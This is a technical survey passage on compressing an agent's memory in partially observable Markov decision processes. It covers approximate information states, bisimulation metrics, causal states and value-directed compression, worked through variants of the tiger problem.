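The agent may therefore lose up to 8 out of a possible 20, although its model is accurate to within one percent at every step. The transition error $\delta$ contributes 3.8 of the 4. It has such a large effect because an error in the transition probabilities can change all future reward and can occur at every step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is uninformative, because the same two errors allow a loss of 200 when the maximum possible reward is 100.

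In some problems the loss comes close to the bound. Suppose an agent must choose between two machines and then keep the one it chose. Each machine pays 1 per step until it breaks. Machine A breaks with probability 0.02 at each step and machine B never breaks. The agent's memory records only whether its machine is working, and its model uses a breakdown probability of 0.01 for both. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0 and $\delta$ is 0.02. Both machines have the same value in the model, so the agent may choose A, which is worth 14.5, over B, which is worth 20. It loses 5.5, and the bound, computed from the span of the model's values, is 6.4. No formula that uses only $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and the span of $\hat V$ could be much tighter.

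The agent that ignores the weak lamp is at the other extreme. Its model is the original tiger problem, in which the optimal values run from 19.4 at even odds to 28.4 at certainty. That makes $\rho(\hat V)$ about 4.5 and $\alpha$ about 23, so the bound on its loss is 46, more than twice what an optimal agent earns from a fresh start. The agent actually loses nothing, because the lamp does not change the best action at any count. For example, opening a door is better than listening once the posterior passes about 0.960, and at a lead of two reports the lamp can lower the posterior only from 0.970 to 0.969.

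The two cases differ in whether the errors affect a choice. At every step, the machine model overestimates the value of the worse option and underestimates the value of the better one. In a few situations the lamp errors are about as large as $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ allow, but they never reverse the order of two actions. The bound has to cover both cases because $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ measure only the size of the errors.

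Subramanian and colleagues give a sharper bound that replaces $\rho(\hat V)\delta$ with the largest actual error in the expected next value of $\hat V$. This helps when the memory contains something irrelevant that the model predicts badly. If the agent stored the settings of the nine uninformative lamps and forecast them poorly, $\delta$ would be large. But $\hat V$ would not depend on those lamps, so the forecasting errors would not increase the sharper bound.

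The looseness is no argument for keeping full beliefs, because it affects them too. An agent with finite memory has to round its belief, for instance by making every probability a multiple of $1/n$. With $m$ hidden states, the total rounding error can reach about $m/2n$. The tiger problem with ten lamps has 2,048 states, so keeping the error below 0.01 takes an $n$ above 102,400. Subramanian and colleagues show that, for rewards no larger than 1 in size, a total error of $\varepsilon$ in the belief costs at most

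$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{6\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.95 and an error of 0.01, this bound is 23.2, while an earlier bound by François-Lavet and others (2019) is 160. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent cannot lose more than 20, so neither bound guarantees anything, even for a full belief that is almost exact.

*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) modifies the proof in a 2019 preliminary version of the AIS theory and obtains a tighter bound for statistics that sort histories into a discrete set of groups. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) bounds the loss from rounding both the hidden states and the observations, which lets an ordinary solver for finite POMDPs handle the result. Its bound for discounted costs requires only the true model to be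 smooth, so it still applies when rounding makes the approximate model jump from one cell to the next.

### Learning the statistic from data

AP1 and AP2 concern rewards and the statistic's own values, which an agent can record without knowing anything about hidden states. Subramanian and colleagues use this to train a neural network to produce an AIS. The network minimises an average over an episode of $T$ steps,

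$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\lambda\,\big(r_t - \hat r(z_t,a_t)\big)^2 + (1-\lambda)\,d(\mu_t,\nu_t)^2\Big],$$

where $\mu_t$ is the true distribution of whatever the network has to predict, $\nu_t$ is the network's prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two errors. The agent never sees $\mu_t$, only one outcome drawn from it, so training uses a substitute that a single outcome is enough to estimate. In the experiments this substitute amounts to the squared error between the predicted average and the outcome.

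An LSTM, a neural network that updates a memory vector at each step, compresses the history. Smaller networks predict the reward and the next observation from this memory, and another chooses the action. After each episode, the agent improves its predictions and then adjusts its policy towards higher reward. The policy learns more slowly, so that the memory has time to stabilize as the policy changes.

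This method may not meet the theorem's conditions, for two reasons. The theorem needs errors that are small after every history and for every action, while training reduces the average error over the histories the agent meets. The squared-error substitute also compares only averages, so it does not penalize a prediction with the right average but the wrong spread. Subramanian and colleagues accept this second limitation in their maze experiments because the mazes are deterministic once the layout is fixed, and they recommend a different distance for environments with real randomness.

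The experiments also trained the memory to predict observations, which is the stronger of the two sets of conditions. In the tiger problem with ten lamps, this training would push the network to remember every lamp. Success with this method therefore cannot show that a network would find the smaller statistic without help.

Subramanian and colleagues compared their agent with a standard agent that also had an LSTM memory but learned without the prediction losses, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). On the smaller problems they also ran planning algorithms that knew the true model. They plotted the median and quartiles over ten random seeds for the small and medium problems and five for the mazes.

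The small problems were the tiger problem, a cheese maze with 11 states and 7 observations, and a voicemail task in which the agent must work out whether a user wants to save or delete a message. Asking gives a reward of -1, a correct choice gives 5, and wrongly deleting a message gives -20. Both agents quickly came close to the planner's performance on all three problems. They beat the planner in the cheese maze, so the planner's score there was not optimal.

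The two medium problems had between about a hundred and a thousand hidden states. In one, a drone crosses a five-by-five grid while avoiding a ground agent that it can see only when close. The AIS and PPO agents did about equally well on this problem. In the other, a rover on a grid of the same size uses a noisy sensor to decide which of three rocks to sample, earning 20 for a good rock and losing 10 for a bad one. The AIS agent did nearly as well as the best planner, while the PPO agent got stuck on a poor policy.

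The largest problems were eleven grid mazes in which the agent sees only a seven-by-seven area in front of it. The AIS agent did better than the PPO agent in most of them, but it failed to learn in both mazes with lava, where a wrong step ends the episode. The PPO agent failed in the two larger mazes with locked rooms and in both mazes where a box holds the key.

These results show that an agent can learn a useful memory from rewards and observations alone. The two agents also used different algorithms to improve their policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the prediction losses. The experiments test the learning method but not the bound, because they compare the rewards that agents earned.

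### Remembering only the recent past

A simpler way to limit memory is to keep only the last $N$ observations and actions. In the original tiger problem this fails for every $N$, but in many problems old observations stop mattering. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (Kara and Yüksel, 2022) shows when such a window is nearly optimal and how fast the loss shrinks as the window grows. Yu and Bertsekas (2008) had already proved that, under certain conditions, some window length is always good enough for long-run average cost, but they did not give that length.

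The method assigns a belief to each window by assuming that the agent held some fixed belief $N$ steps ago and running the Bayes filter forward through the window from there. The assigned belief is wrong to the extent that the agent's true belief at that time differed from the fixed one. The error is small if the filter is stable, meaning that different beliefs converge when updated with the same observations.

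Kara and Yüksel take a test for stability from McDonald and Yüksel (2020). It uses the overlap between two distributions, which is found by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome and adding these up. Let $D_T$ be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and let $D_O$ be the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. If the assumed starting belief rules out nothing that the true one allows, the expected total variation distance between the two beliefs after $n$ steps is at most

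$$2\big[(1-D_T)(2-D_O)\big]^n.$$

If the product in the brackets is below 1, the error shrinks exponentially with the length of the window.

In the tiger problem, listening never moves the tiger, so $D_T$ is 0. The two observation distributions, 0.85/0.15 and 0.15/0.85, have an overlap of 0.3. The product is 1.7, so the test gives no guarantee. If the tiger instead switches sides with probability 0.3 each time the agent listens, $D_T$ is 0.6 and the product is $0.4 \times 1.7 = 0.68$. After ten steps, the expected error is at most 0.042 out of a maximum of 2. Old reports are nearly useless in this version because the tiger has probably moved since.

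Failing the test does not prove that windows are bad. If the agent could see the state perfectly, a window of one observation would be enough, even though $D_O$ would be 0 and the product could exceed 1.

A window also saves memory differently from an information state, because it keeps everything recent and drops everything old, regardless of relevance. In the tiger problem with ten lamps, a window of ten observations holds 110 bits, of which 100 are lamp readings.

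### Acting on a single best guess

A certainty-equivalent policy keeps no measure of its uncertainty. It estimates the hidden state and acts as if the estimate were correct, using the policy that would be optimal if the state were visible. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, this is optimal when the estimate is the posterior mean. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses the AIS theorem to bound the loss in other problems. Its bounds also cover estimates that don't come from a posterior, such as a simple formula applied to the last few observations.

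Let $\eta$ be the largest expected distance between the true state and the estimate after any history. Suppose that moving the state by one unit changes the cost of an action by at most $L_c$, and changes the distribution of the next state by at most $L_P$ in Wasserstein distance. The estimate then behaves like an AIS with errors

$$\varepsilon = L_c\,\eta, \qquad \delta = L_P\,\eta + \eta.$$

The first term of $\delta$ arises because the agent predicts from a slightly wrong current state. The second arises because its next estimate will also differ from the next state. As before, the loss is at most twice the accumulated error, converted to reward using the steepest slope of the value function for the visible-state problem. Bozkurt and colleagues extend the result to agents that estimate only a coarser version of the state, such as the tiger's position without the lamps.

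The bound is useful when the agent can locate the state accurately and small mistakes have small consequences. Neither is true in the tiger problem. An agent that knew where the tiger was would open the other door at every step and never listen. A certainty-equivalent agent copies this policy, so it also opens a door at every step, but with an even chance of finding the tiger. Its expected reward is −45 per step, or −900 in total with discounting, compared with 19.4 for the optimal policy. Bozkurt and colleagues warn more generally that a certainty-equivalent agent never gives up reward to learn the state, even when it has the option.

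### When only the worst case counts

An agent that wants to limit its worst possible outcome needs to know which states are possible, but not how probable they are. *Approximate Information States for Worst-case Control of Uncertain Systems* (2022) shows that the conditional range, the set of states consistent with the history, is an exact information state for such an agent. In the tiger problem, both positions remain possible after any sequence of reports, so this set never changes and the agent needs no memory. It would listen forever, for a total discounted loss of 20, because it could lose 100 at once by opening a door.

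The approximate theory also applies to worst-case control, with sets in place of distributions. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) measures a single error $\varepsilon$ by the Hausdorff distance between two sets, which is the largest distance from a point in either set to the other set. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that planning with such a statistic has a bounded loss. It tests learning only on a toy problem and leaves open how to construct good approximate statistics other than by rounding the state.

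### Why a good policy need not contain an AIS

All these results show that if a statistic has small errors, planning with it gives a good policy. They do not imply that an agent with a good policy has a memory with small errors.

Suppose that one of the lamps that carry no information about the tiger now gives the agent a reward of 1 at every step while it is on, whatever the agent does. After many readings, the agent could predict this reward almost perfectly. A statistic that ignores the lamp must make the same prediction whether the lamp is on or off, so its $\varepsilon$ is at least about 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.95, this error alone allows a loss of 20. But the reward is the same for every action, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring the lamp. The net count of tiger reports still supports an optimal policy, even though it is a poor AIS.

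Like the exact conditions, AP1 and AP2 require more than an agent needs to carry out one good policy, so good performance doesn't prove that an agent's memory is an AIS, let alone a belief. If an AIS much smaller than the belief has small enough errors, an agent can do well without the full belief.

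## Bisimulation of states, beliefs and histories

P1 and P2 test whether a proposed statistic is an information state, but they don't show how to find one. Bisimulation can construct one from a complete model of the problem by identifying which situations an agent can treat as the same. Computer scientists developed the idea to decide when two concurrent programs behave alike. It is simplest when the agent can see the state, which makes the problem a Markov decision process (MDP).

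### Merging states that behave alike

Givan, Dean and Greig (2003), in *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, carried bisimulation over to MDPs. An equivalence relation sorts the states into classes. It is a bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $s'$ in the same class satisfy, for every action $a$ and every class $C$,

$$R(s,a) = R(s',a), \qquad \Pr(C \mid s,a) = \Pr(C \mid s',a),$$

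where $\Pr(C \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state lies in $C$. Putting every state in a class of its own always satisfies this. The useful relation is the largest one, which merges as many states as possible, and two states are bisimilar if that relation puts them together. The class then meets P1 and P2, so an agent can plan with the classes alone and still act optimally.

The definition looks circular because its condition refers to the classes it defines. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) avoids this problem by starting with groups that are too large and splitting them. The algorithm first groups states with equal rewards. It then separates any two states in a group that have different probabilities of moving into some group. Each split can expose new differences elsewhere, so the algorithm repeats the check until nothing changes.

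A four-state example adapted from *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) shows the process. There is only one action. State $v$ gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other states give no reward. States $u$ and $v$ always return to themselves, while $s$ and $t$ each move to $u$ or $v$ with equal probability.

| Round | Groups | Reason for the next split |
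| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | {s, t, u, v} | $v$ pays a reward and the others do not |
| 1 | {s, t, u}, {v} | $s$ and $t$ can move to $v$, but $u$ cannot |
| 2 | {s, t}, {u}, {v} | None |

The same procedure can remove a whole variable. In an example from Dean and Givan, three yes-or-no variables $A$, $B$ and $C$ make eight states, and the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever $A$ is true. If $A$ is false, its chance of becoming true depends on $B$. The algorithm starts with the groups "$A$" and "not $A$", splits the second according to $B$, and stops with three groups. $B$ affects $C$, but $C$ never affects $A$ or $B$, so the algorithm removes $C$ without anyone having marked it as irrelevant.

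The number of splits grows only in proportion to the number of final groups, but describing the groups can be harder. Dean and Givan prove that finding the coarsest grouping is NP-hard if the algorithm must state each group as a logical formula in simplest form. Finding the groups can therefore be hard even when there are few of them.

### From classes to distances

Suppose $t$ moves to $v$ with probability 0.501 instead of 0.5. Then $s$ and $t$ are no longer bisimilar, and the four-state problem has four classes instead of three. With a discount factor of 0.95, $v$ is worth 20, $s$ is worth 9.5 and $t$ is worth 9.519, so the extra class separates two states whose values differ by only 0.019. A small difference in reward can also split a class. If $v$ gave no reward, all four states would form one class, but a reward of one millionth would be enough to break it up. Probabilities estimated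 from data almost never agree exactly, so with estimates almost no states would be merged.

Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a distance. In the form they use in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2005), the distance between two states satisfies

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big\{ |R(s,a)-R(s',a)| + c\,W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\,P(\cdot \mid s',a)\big) \Big\},$$

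where $c$ is a number below 1, usually the discount factor, and $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance with $d$ itself as the cost of moving probability from one state to another. Since $d$ appears on both sides, they solve for it by iteration. They start with all distances at zero, put these into the right-hand side to obtain new distances, and repeat. Each round shrinks the remaining error by the factor $c$, so there is exactly one solution. Its value is zero precisely when two states are bisimilar.

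In the example, $d(u,v)$ must equal $1 + 0.95\,d(u,v)$, which makes it 20. The next-state distributions of $s$ and $t$ differ by 0.001 of probability, which has to travel a distance of 20, so

$$d(s,t) = 0.95 \times 0.001 \times 20 = 0.019.$$

This is exactly the difference in value. In general the distance is an upper bound: if $\gamma \le c$, then

$$|V^*(s) - V^*(s')| \le d(s,s').$$

The proof is by induction on value iteration for $V^*$, starting from zero. If the current estimate $V_n$ differs between any two states by at most $d$, then $V_n$ is one of the test functions that define $W_d$. The averages of $V_n$ over the two next-state distributions therefore differ by at most $W_d$, and the next estimate differs by at most the right-hand side of the equation for $d$, which equals $d$.

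The distance also changes continuously with the model. If only the transition probabilities change, and by at most $\eta$ in total variation (on the scale from 0 to 1), no distance changes by more than $2Bc\,\eta/(1-c)^2$, where $B$ is the largest difference between two rewards for the same action. For the change from 0.5 to 0.501, this bound is 0.76, forty times the actual change, but it shrinks in proportion to $\eta$.

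Ferns and colleagues tested the distance on a grid of 25 cells, merging cells that lay within a chosen tolerance of each other. They compared it with a distance that replaces $W_d$ with total variation between bisimulation classes. At a discount factor of 0.9, the total-variation distance abruptly went from merging no cells to merging all of them as the tolerance rose, which makes it nearly useless for merging only some. But it was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, because the Wasserstein version requires solving a transport problem for every action and every pair of states in every round.

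### Three versions when the state is hidden

An agent in a POMDP does not see states, so researchers have had to choose whether to merge hidden states, beliefs or histories. They have also disagreed about whether the observations of merged items have to match. These choices determine whether merging can ignore the ten lamps behind the tiger's doors, in the version where the lamps never change and have no connection to the tiger.

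One option is to merge hidden states that have equal rewards, equal probabilities of moving into each class of merged states, and equal probabilities of producing each observation. The agent then keeps a belief over classes instead of individual states. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) credits a definition of this kind to Pineau (2004). Merging these states removes the sealed box that records the tiger's earlier positions, since states that differ only in the box's contents produce the same rewards and observations. It doesn't help with the lamps, because the readings depend on each lamp's setting, so no two of the 2,048 hidden states match.

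Dropping the condition on observations would leave two classes, "tiger left" and "tiger right". This works for these lamps, but it fails when a lamp gives information about the tiger. In the version where the first lamp usually matches the tiger's side, the lamp still affects neither the reward nor the tiger, so the reduced condition would merge its two settings. An agent that tracked only the two remaining classes could not weigh the next lamp reading correctly. Matching observations prevents this mistake, but it also means keeping every lamp.

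Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, define bisimulation differently. They call two hidden states bisimilar if the states produce the same observations and are equally likely to follow each earlier state, whatever their rewards. They prove that the Bayes filter can never distinguish such states. They also prove that the posterior over hidden states is the coarsest memory that meets their requirements. This doesn't show that agents need full beliefs, because they require, as Hauskrecht does, that two histories with the same memory have the same posterior, which rules out anything smaller than the posterior.

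A second option is to merge beliefs that give the same predictions. Castro, Panangaden and Precup call two beliefs trajectory equivalent if, for every sequence of future actions, they assign the same probability to every finite sequence of rewards and observations. This can merge beliefs that matching hidden states would keep separate. Suppose a coin under a cup lies heads up, lies tails up, or will be tossed when someone lifts the cup. No two of these three hidden states match. But certainty that the coin will be tossed gives the same predictions as an even belief over heads and tails, so the two beliefs are equivalent.

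In the lamps problem, however, predicting the next observation already requires the full belief, so trajectory equivalence merges no two beliefs.

The remaining option is to treat each belief as a state of an MDP and apply Givan and colleagues' definition to those states. Two beliefs match if every action has the same expected reward from both and the same probability of leading into each class of beliefs. The condition does not mention observations, which matter only through the beliefs they lead to. From a fresh start with unrelated lamps, the posterior $p$ for the tiger's side meets P1 and P2, so all reachable beliefs with the same $p$ form one class. These classes leave out the lamps, though the same definition keeps the first lamp if it is a clue.

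| What the agent merges | What has to match | Sealed box | Ten unrelated lamps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden states | Rewards, observations, next classes | Dropped | Kept |
| Beliefs, by trajectory | All future rewards and observations | Dropped | Kept |
| Beliefs, by reward alone | Expected rewards, next classes | Dropped | Dropped |

In a 2010 thesis on reducing POMDPs, Wolfe gives the example of a soccer-playing robot that can ignore the noise and movement of the spectators. Standard formulations assume that a useful abstraction must include everything the robot can sense, and Wolfe set out to remove that assumption.

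Matching on reward alone has the same weakness as P2: it compares the probabilities of the next classes but doesn't account for which observation leads to which class. Castro, Panangaden and Precup show the same problem in weak belief bisimulation, which requires equal probabilities for rewards, next observations and next classes, but doesn't require each observation to lead to the same class. Suppose a high or low tone sounds with equal probability, followed by a red or blue light. In one world, red follows the high tone and blue follows the low tone. In another, the pairings are reversed. Before the tone, both tones and both lights are equally likely in each world, so the weak definition merges the two worlds. An agent that had merged them could not predict the light after hearing the tone. Their strong version requires each observation to lead to equivalent beliefs, and they prove that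 it is identical to trajectory equivalence.

That link serves the same purpose as P2a, so an agent that has to update its own memory needs it. The agent can still leave out the observation probabilities, so it doesn't need to remember the unrelated lamps.

Constructing the classes this way still requires the full belief process, which usually has infinitely many beliefs. Bisimulation on reward defines a smaller memory but doesn't provide an efficient way to find it. An agent that later uses that memory doesn't have to repeat the construction.

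### Predictive states and causal states

A predictive state representation (PSR) describes an agent's situation entirely through forecasts of what it could observe. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "lift the cup and see heads". Its probability is the chance of those observations if the agent takes those actions. As Castro, Panangaden and Precup report, Littman and others (2002) showed that the probabilities of all tests follow from those of a set of core tests, and that there are never more core tests than hidden states.

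The usual version is linear. Let $q(h)$ be the list of core-test probabilities after history $h$. Every test $x$ then has a fixed list of weights $m_x$ with $\Pr(x \mid h) = m_x \cdot q(h)$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the agent updates each core test $x_i$ by dividing one forecast by another:

$$\Pr(x_i \mid h,a,o) = \frac{m_{aox_i} \cdot q(h)}{m_{ao} \cdot q(h)}.$$

Here $aox_i$ is the test that begins with $a$ and $o$ and continues with $x_i$. A PSR uses no hidden states and can be smaller than a belief. In the cup example, two core tests (heads and tails) replace three hidden states. But a PSR must forecast every test, including those that involve lamp readings, so the tiger problem with ten lamps needs 2,048 core tests, as many as it has hidden states. Even a nonlinear version that stored only eleven numbers would use ten of them for the lamps.

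Causal states come from computational mechanics, a field that studies how much memory a random process requires. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) puts two histories in the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that may follow. The current causal state, the action and the next observation together determine the next causal state, so an agent can update its memory from these alone. Among memories that predict the future as well as possible, this one makes the fewest distinctions, but the number of causal states can still be infinite. Even the tiger problem without lamps, which has two hidden states, has a separate causal state for every net count of reports.

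Zhang and colleagues connect causal states to bisimulation by including the reward in the observation and treating every history as a state of one large MDP. Their introduction describes causal states as equivalent to the coarsest bisimilar partition, but their theorem states only that histories in the same causal state are bisimilar. The converse is false under the definition they quote, which only requires rewards and next classes to match. For example, two histories with the same tiger reports and different lamp readings are bisimilar, but they lead to different predictions of future lamp readings, so they belong to different causal states.

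The paper's own illustration of bisimulation is a dishwashing robot that ignores a change of wallpaper. If the robot can see the wallpaper and the pattern lasts, earlier glimpses help predict later ones, so a causal state has to remember the pattern. The theorem that does hold guarantees an optimal policy, but it gives no reason to think that causal states are the smallest memory needed to earn reward.

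The same gap appears in a debate about brains. Some accounts of predictive processing, which holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, suggest that the brain's model copies the structure of its environment. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) argues that the model and the environment need only be behaviourally equivalent, meaning that they emit the same observations over time. The paper's POMDPs have no rewards. This equivalence allows a model with fewer parts than the world, as with the cup, but would not allow one that leaves out visible lamps.

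### Rewards under actions nobody takes

Like P1, bisimulation on reward alone preserves the expected reward of every action, including bad ones, so it keeps more than a good policy needs. Suppose we add a button to the tiger problem that gives a reward of −50 if the first lamp is on and −60 if it is off, and changes nothing else. No sensible agent would press it, since listening gives a reward of −1. But the button's expected reward differs between beliefs that give different probabilities that the lamp is on. Those beliefs are therefore no longer bisimilar, and a memory that preserves bisimulation must include the lamp again.

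The distance is even more sensitive. If one agent is certain the lamp is on and another is certain it is off, and both have the same $p$, their rewards for pressing the button differ by 10. They could press it again at every later step, so the distance $D$ between their beliefs satisfies $D = 10 + 0.95D$. This gives $D = 200$, even though their optimal values are equal. The bound on value differences still holds, but it doesn't help determine what the agent can forget.

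An obvious repair is to compare only the actions an agent actually takes. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, defines a distance tied to a policy $\pi$, in effect replacing the maximum over actions with an average:

$$d^\pi(s,s') = |R^\pi(s)-R^\pi(s')| + \gamma\,W_{d^\pi}\big(P^\pi(\cdot \mid s),\,P^\pi(\cdot \mid s')\big).$$

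$R^\pi$ and $P^\pi$ are the expected reward and the next-state distribution when the agent follows $\pi$. This distance no longer depends on the unused button, and it bounds the difference in value under $\pi$.

In the tiger problem, a bisimulation distance computed under a given policy discards too much information about beliefs. Suppose the agent follows the optimal rule of opening a door once one side leads by two reports. It opens the right-hand door when the left leads by two, and the left-hand door when the right does. Both actions have an expected payoff of +6.7 and reset the problem, so the distance between the two beliefs is zero. Yet an agent that confused them would open the door with the tiger behind it 97 percent of the time. A poor policy merges even more beliefs. If the agent always listens, it earns −1 at every step whatever it believes, so the distance between any two beliefs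 is zero, and an agent that relied on the distance would have no way to discover a better policy.

Full bisimulation avoids this by comparing each door's payoffs separately, so it also cannot ignore the button. A statistic for one good policy has to record which action to take now and whatever the agent needs to choose later actions, and neither distance measures exactly that.

### Learning the distance

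Exact distances are impractical to compute when states are images or long histories, so researchers train neural networks to place states at roughly the right distances from one another. Castro's 2019 method assumes a deterministic environment, so each state has a single successor under each action and the transport problem reduces to looking up the distance between two successors. The method gave the first differentiable training objective for bisimulation distances with continuous states.

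For random environments, Castro and others (2021) proposed MICo, a shortcut that draws the two next states independently and averages the distance between them, instead of searching for the joint distribution that minimizes this average. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding MICo to deep reinforcement learning agents gave statistically significant improvements on Atari games and simulated control tasks.

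With this shortcut, a state can have a positive distance from itself. In the four-state example, two independent draws from $s$ end in different states half the time, and $u$ and $v$ are 20 apart, so the MICo distance from $s$ to itself is $0.95 \times 0.5 \times 20 = 9.5$. The networks effectively learn a corrected distance, which is the MICo distance minus the average of the two states' self-distances. Between the original $s$ and the altered $t$, which moves to $v$ with probability 0.501, the corrected distance is 0.000019, a thousandth of their difference in value. The corrected distance therefore no longer bounds value differences, as the 2021 work had already shown. Castro, Kastner and colleagues recover a bound by adding a term, and they prove that a network's finite list of numbers can represent the corrected distance with little distortion. Agents trained with their version performed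 about as well as agents trained with MICo.

Higher scores are weak evidence that these networks forget irrelevant inputs. Scores do not show which parts of the screen an agent ignores, and any training signal may raise them by making learning faster or more stable.

The experiments with partial observability don't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next observation and reward, then optionally sorted its memory into discrete states. They tested it on small grid mazes with known causal states, a three-dimensional maze, and Atari games with flickering screens, and found that the learned memories helped agents learn policies efficiently. A flickering screen hides relevant information at random, so it tests whether the agent can remember. It doesn't test whether the agent can forget irrelevant details like the lamps, which the training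 objective rewards it for remembering.

Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023), in *The Wasserstein Believer*, use bisimulation to help learn beliefs rather than to replace them. Their method learns a simplified model of the environment, with guarantees that it stays close to the original in bisimulation distance. A second network learns to update a belief over the simplified states. Learning the simplified model requires access to the true hidden states during training, which a simulator can provide. The model also has to reproduce the observations, so it would have to represent the lamps.

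A memory trained to predict observations learns about everything the agent can see, relevant or not, but it can learn from the first step, before the agent has found any reward. Until the agent finds one, every reward in its data is zero, and a distance of zero between all states satisfies the bisimulation equation perfectly. In the corridor problem, where the agent sees a code and types it into a keypad ten steps later, a memory trained only to match rewards gets no training signal to keep the code until the agent has typed it correctly at least once.

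## Value-directed compression of beliefs

Value-directed compression, introduced by Poupart and Boutilier in *Value-Directed Compression of POMDPs* (2002), replaces the belief with a shorter list of numbers, each a weighted sum of the belief's entries. The weights are chosen so that the list still determines the expected reward of every conditional plan. Bisimulation on beliefs also defines a small memory, but finding its classes means sorting infinitely many beliefs, while value-directed compression needs only linear algebra on finite matrices.

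The method relies on plan values being linear in the belief. From belief $b$, a conditional plan is worth $b \cdot \alpha$, where the vector $\alpha$ lists the plan's value from each hidden state. The number of plans grows very fast. With $A$ actions and $O$ observations, $n$ plans for the later steps give $A n^O$ plans that start one step earlier (Krishnamurthy, 2015, *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*). With three actions and four observations, 3 one-step plans become 243 two-step plans and more than ten billion three-step plans. But all their vectors lie in a space with as many dimensions as there are hidden states, and sometimes in a much smaller one.

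### The two matrix conditions

For each action $a$ and observation $o$, let $T^{a,o}$ be the matrix with entries

$$T^{a,o}(s,s') = T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o).$$

If $b$ is a row vector, $b\,T^{a,o}$ is the output of the Bayes filter before rescaling. A plan that starts with action $a$ and continues with a plan of value $\alpha_o$ after observation $o$ has the value vector

$$\alpha = R_a + \gamma \sum_o T^{a,o}\alpha_o,$$

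where $R_a$ lists the expected reward of $a$ in each state.

The compression is a matrix $F$ with one row per hidden state and $k$ columns. The agent keeps the $k$ numbers $\tilde b = bF$ instead of $b$. The compression is lossless if there are smaller vectors $\tilde R_a$ and matrices $\tilde T^{a,o}$ such that, for every action and observation,

$$R_a = F\tilde R_a, \qquad T^{a,o}F = F\tilde T^{a,o}.$$

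The first condition lets the agent compute expected rewards from $\tilde b$. The second lets it update $\tilde b$ directly, since $b\,T^{a,o}F = \tilde b\,\tilde T^{a,o}$. The agent doesn't need to rescale the updated belief, because multiplying a belief by a constant multiplies every plan's value by the same constant.

These conditions preserve the value of every plan. A one-step plan has the vector $R_a = F\tilde R_a$. If the later plans have vectors $\alpha_o = F\tilde\alpha_o$, then substituting into the formula for $\alpha$ gives

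$$\alpha = F\Big(\tilde R_a + \gamma\sum_o \tilde T^{a,o}\tilde\alpha_o\Big),$$

so the longer plan's vector is also a combination of the columns of $F$, and its value is a function of $\tilde b$.

### Building the subspace

The columns of $F$ must span a space that contains every reward vector and is closed under multiplication by every $T^{a,o}$. The smallest such space is called a Krylov subspace, and the algorithm builds it from the rewards outwards:

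1. Take the reward vectors as the first columns, leaving out any that is a linear combination of the others.
2. Multiply each column by every $T^{a,o}$, and add the product as a new column unless it is a linear combination of the columns already there.
3. Repeat with the new columns until no product adds anything.
4. Solve the two conditions for $\tilde R_a$ and $\tilde T^{a,o}$.

The procedure stops after at most as many columns as there are hidden states, and no lossless linear compression has fewer columns than the one it finds.

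In *Exploiting Structure to Efficiently Solve Large Scale Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Poupart (2005) explains that each row of $F$ is the compressed version of one hidden state. If two rows are identical, the method has merged those states. If a row is halfway between two others, its state is equivalent to an even belief over those two. For example, a "maybe" state might be equivalent to an even belief over "yes" and "no". This kind of compression requires structure in the problem. Poupart and Boutilier point out that if the transition matrix and rewards were drawn at random, the rewards would almost never fall in a smaller closed subspace.

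### The tiger with one lamp

Take the tiger problem with a single lamp that never changes and has no connection to the tiger. There are four hidden states, in the order (left, on), (left, off), (right, on), (right, off). The reward vectors are

$$\begin{aligned} R_{\text{listen}} &= (-1,-1,-1,-1),\\ R_{\text{open right}} &= (10,10,-100,-100),\\ R_{\text{open left}} &= (-100,-100,10,10). \end{aligned}$$

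The two door vectors add up to 90 times the listening vector, so only two of the three are independent.

Suppose first that the agent gets no reports about the lamp. Hearing "left" multiplies the four entries of a vector by 0.85, 0.85, 0.15 and 0.15, and hearing "right" multiplies them by 0.15, 0.15, 0.85 and 0.85. Both keep a vector of the form $(x,x,y,y)$ in that form. Opening a door resets the tiger, so the matrices for that action turn $(x,x,y,y)$ into a vector with four equal entries. The algorithm therefore stops at two dimensions, and the compressed belief is equivalent to the posterior $p$ for the tiger's side.

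Now let the agent also receive a lamp reading that is correct 15 times out of 16. There are four possible observations after listening. Because listening has the same reward in every state, multiplying $R_{\text{listen}}$ by the four matrices gives, apart from the sign, the probability of each observation in each state:

| Observation | Left, on | Left, off | Right, on | Right, off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
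| "Left", lamp reads on | 0.797 | 0.053 | 0.141 | 0.009 |
| "Left", lamp reads off | 0.053 | 0.797 | 0.009 | 0.141 |
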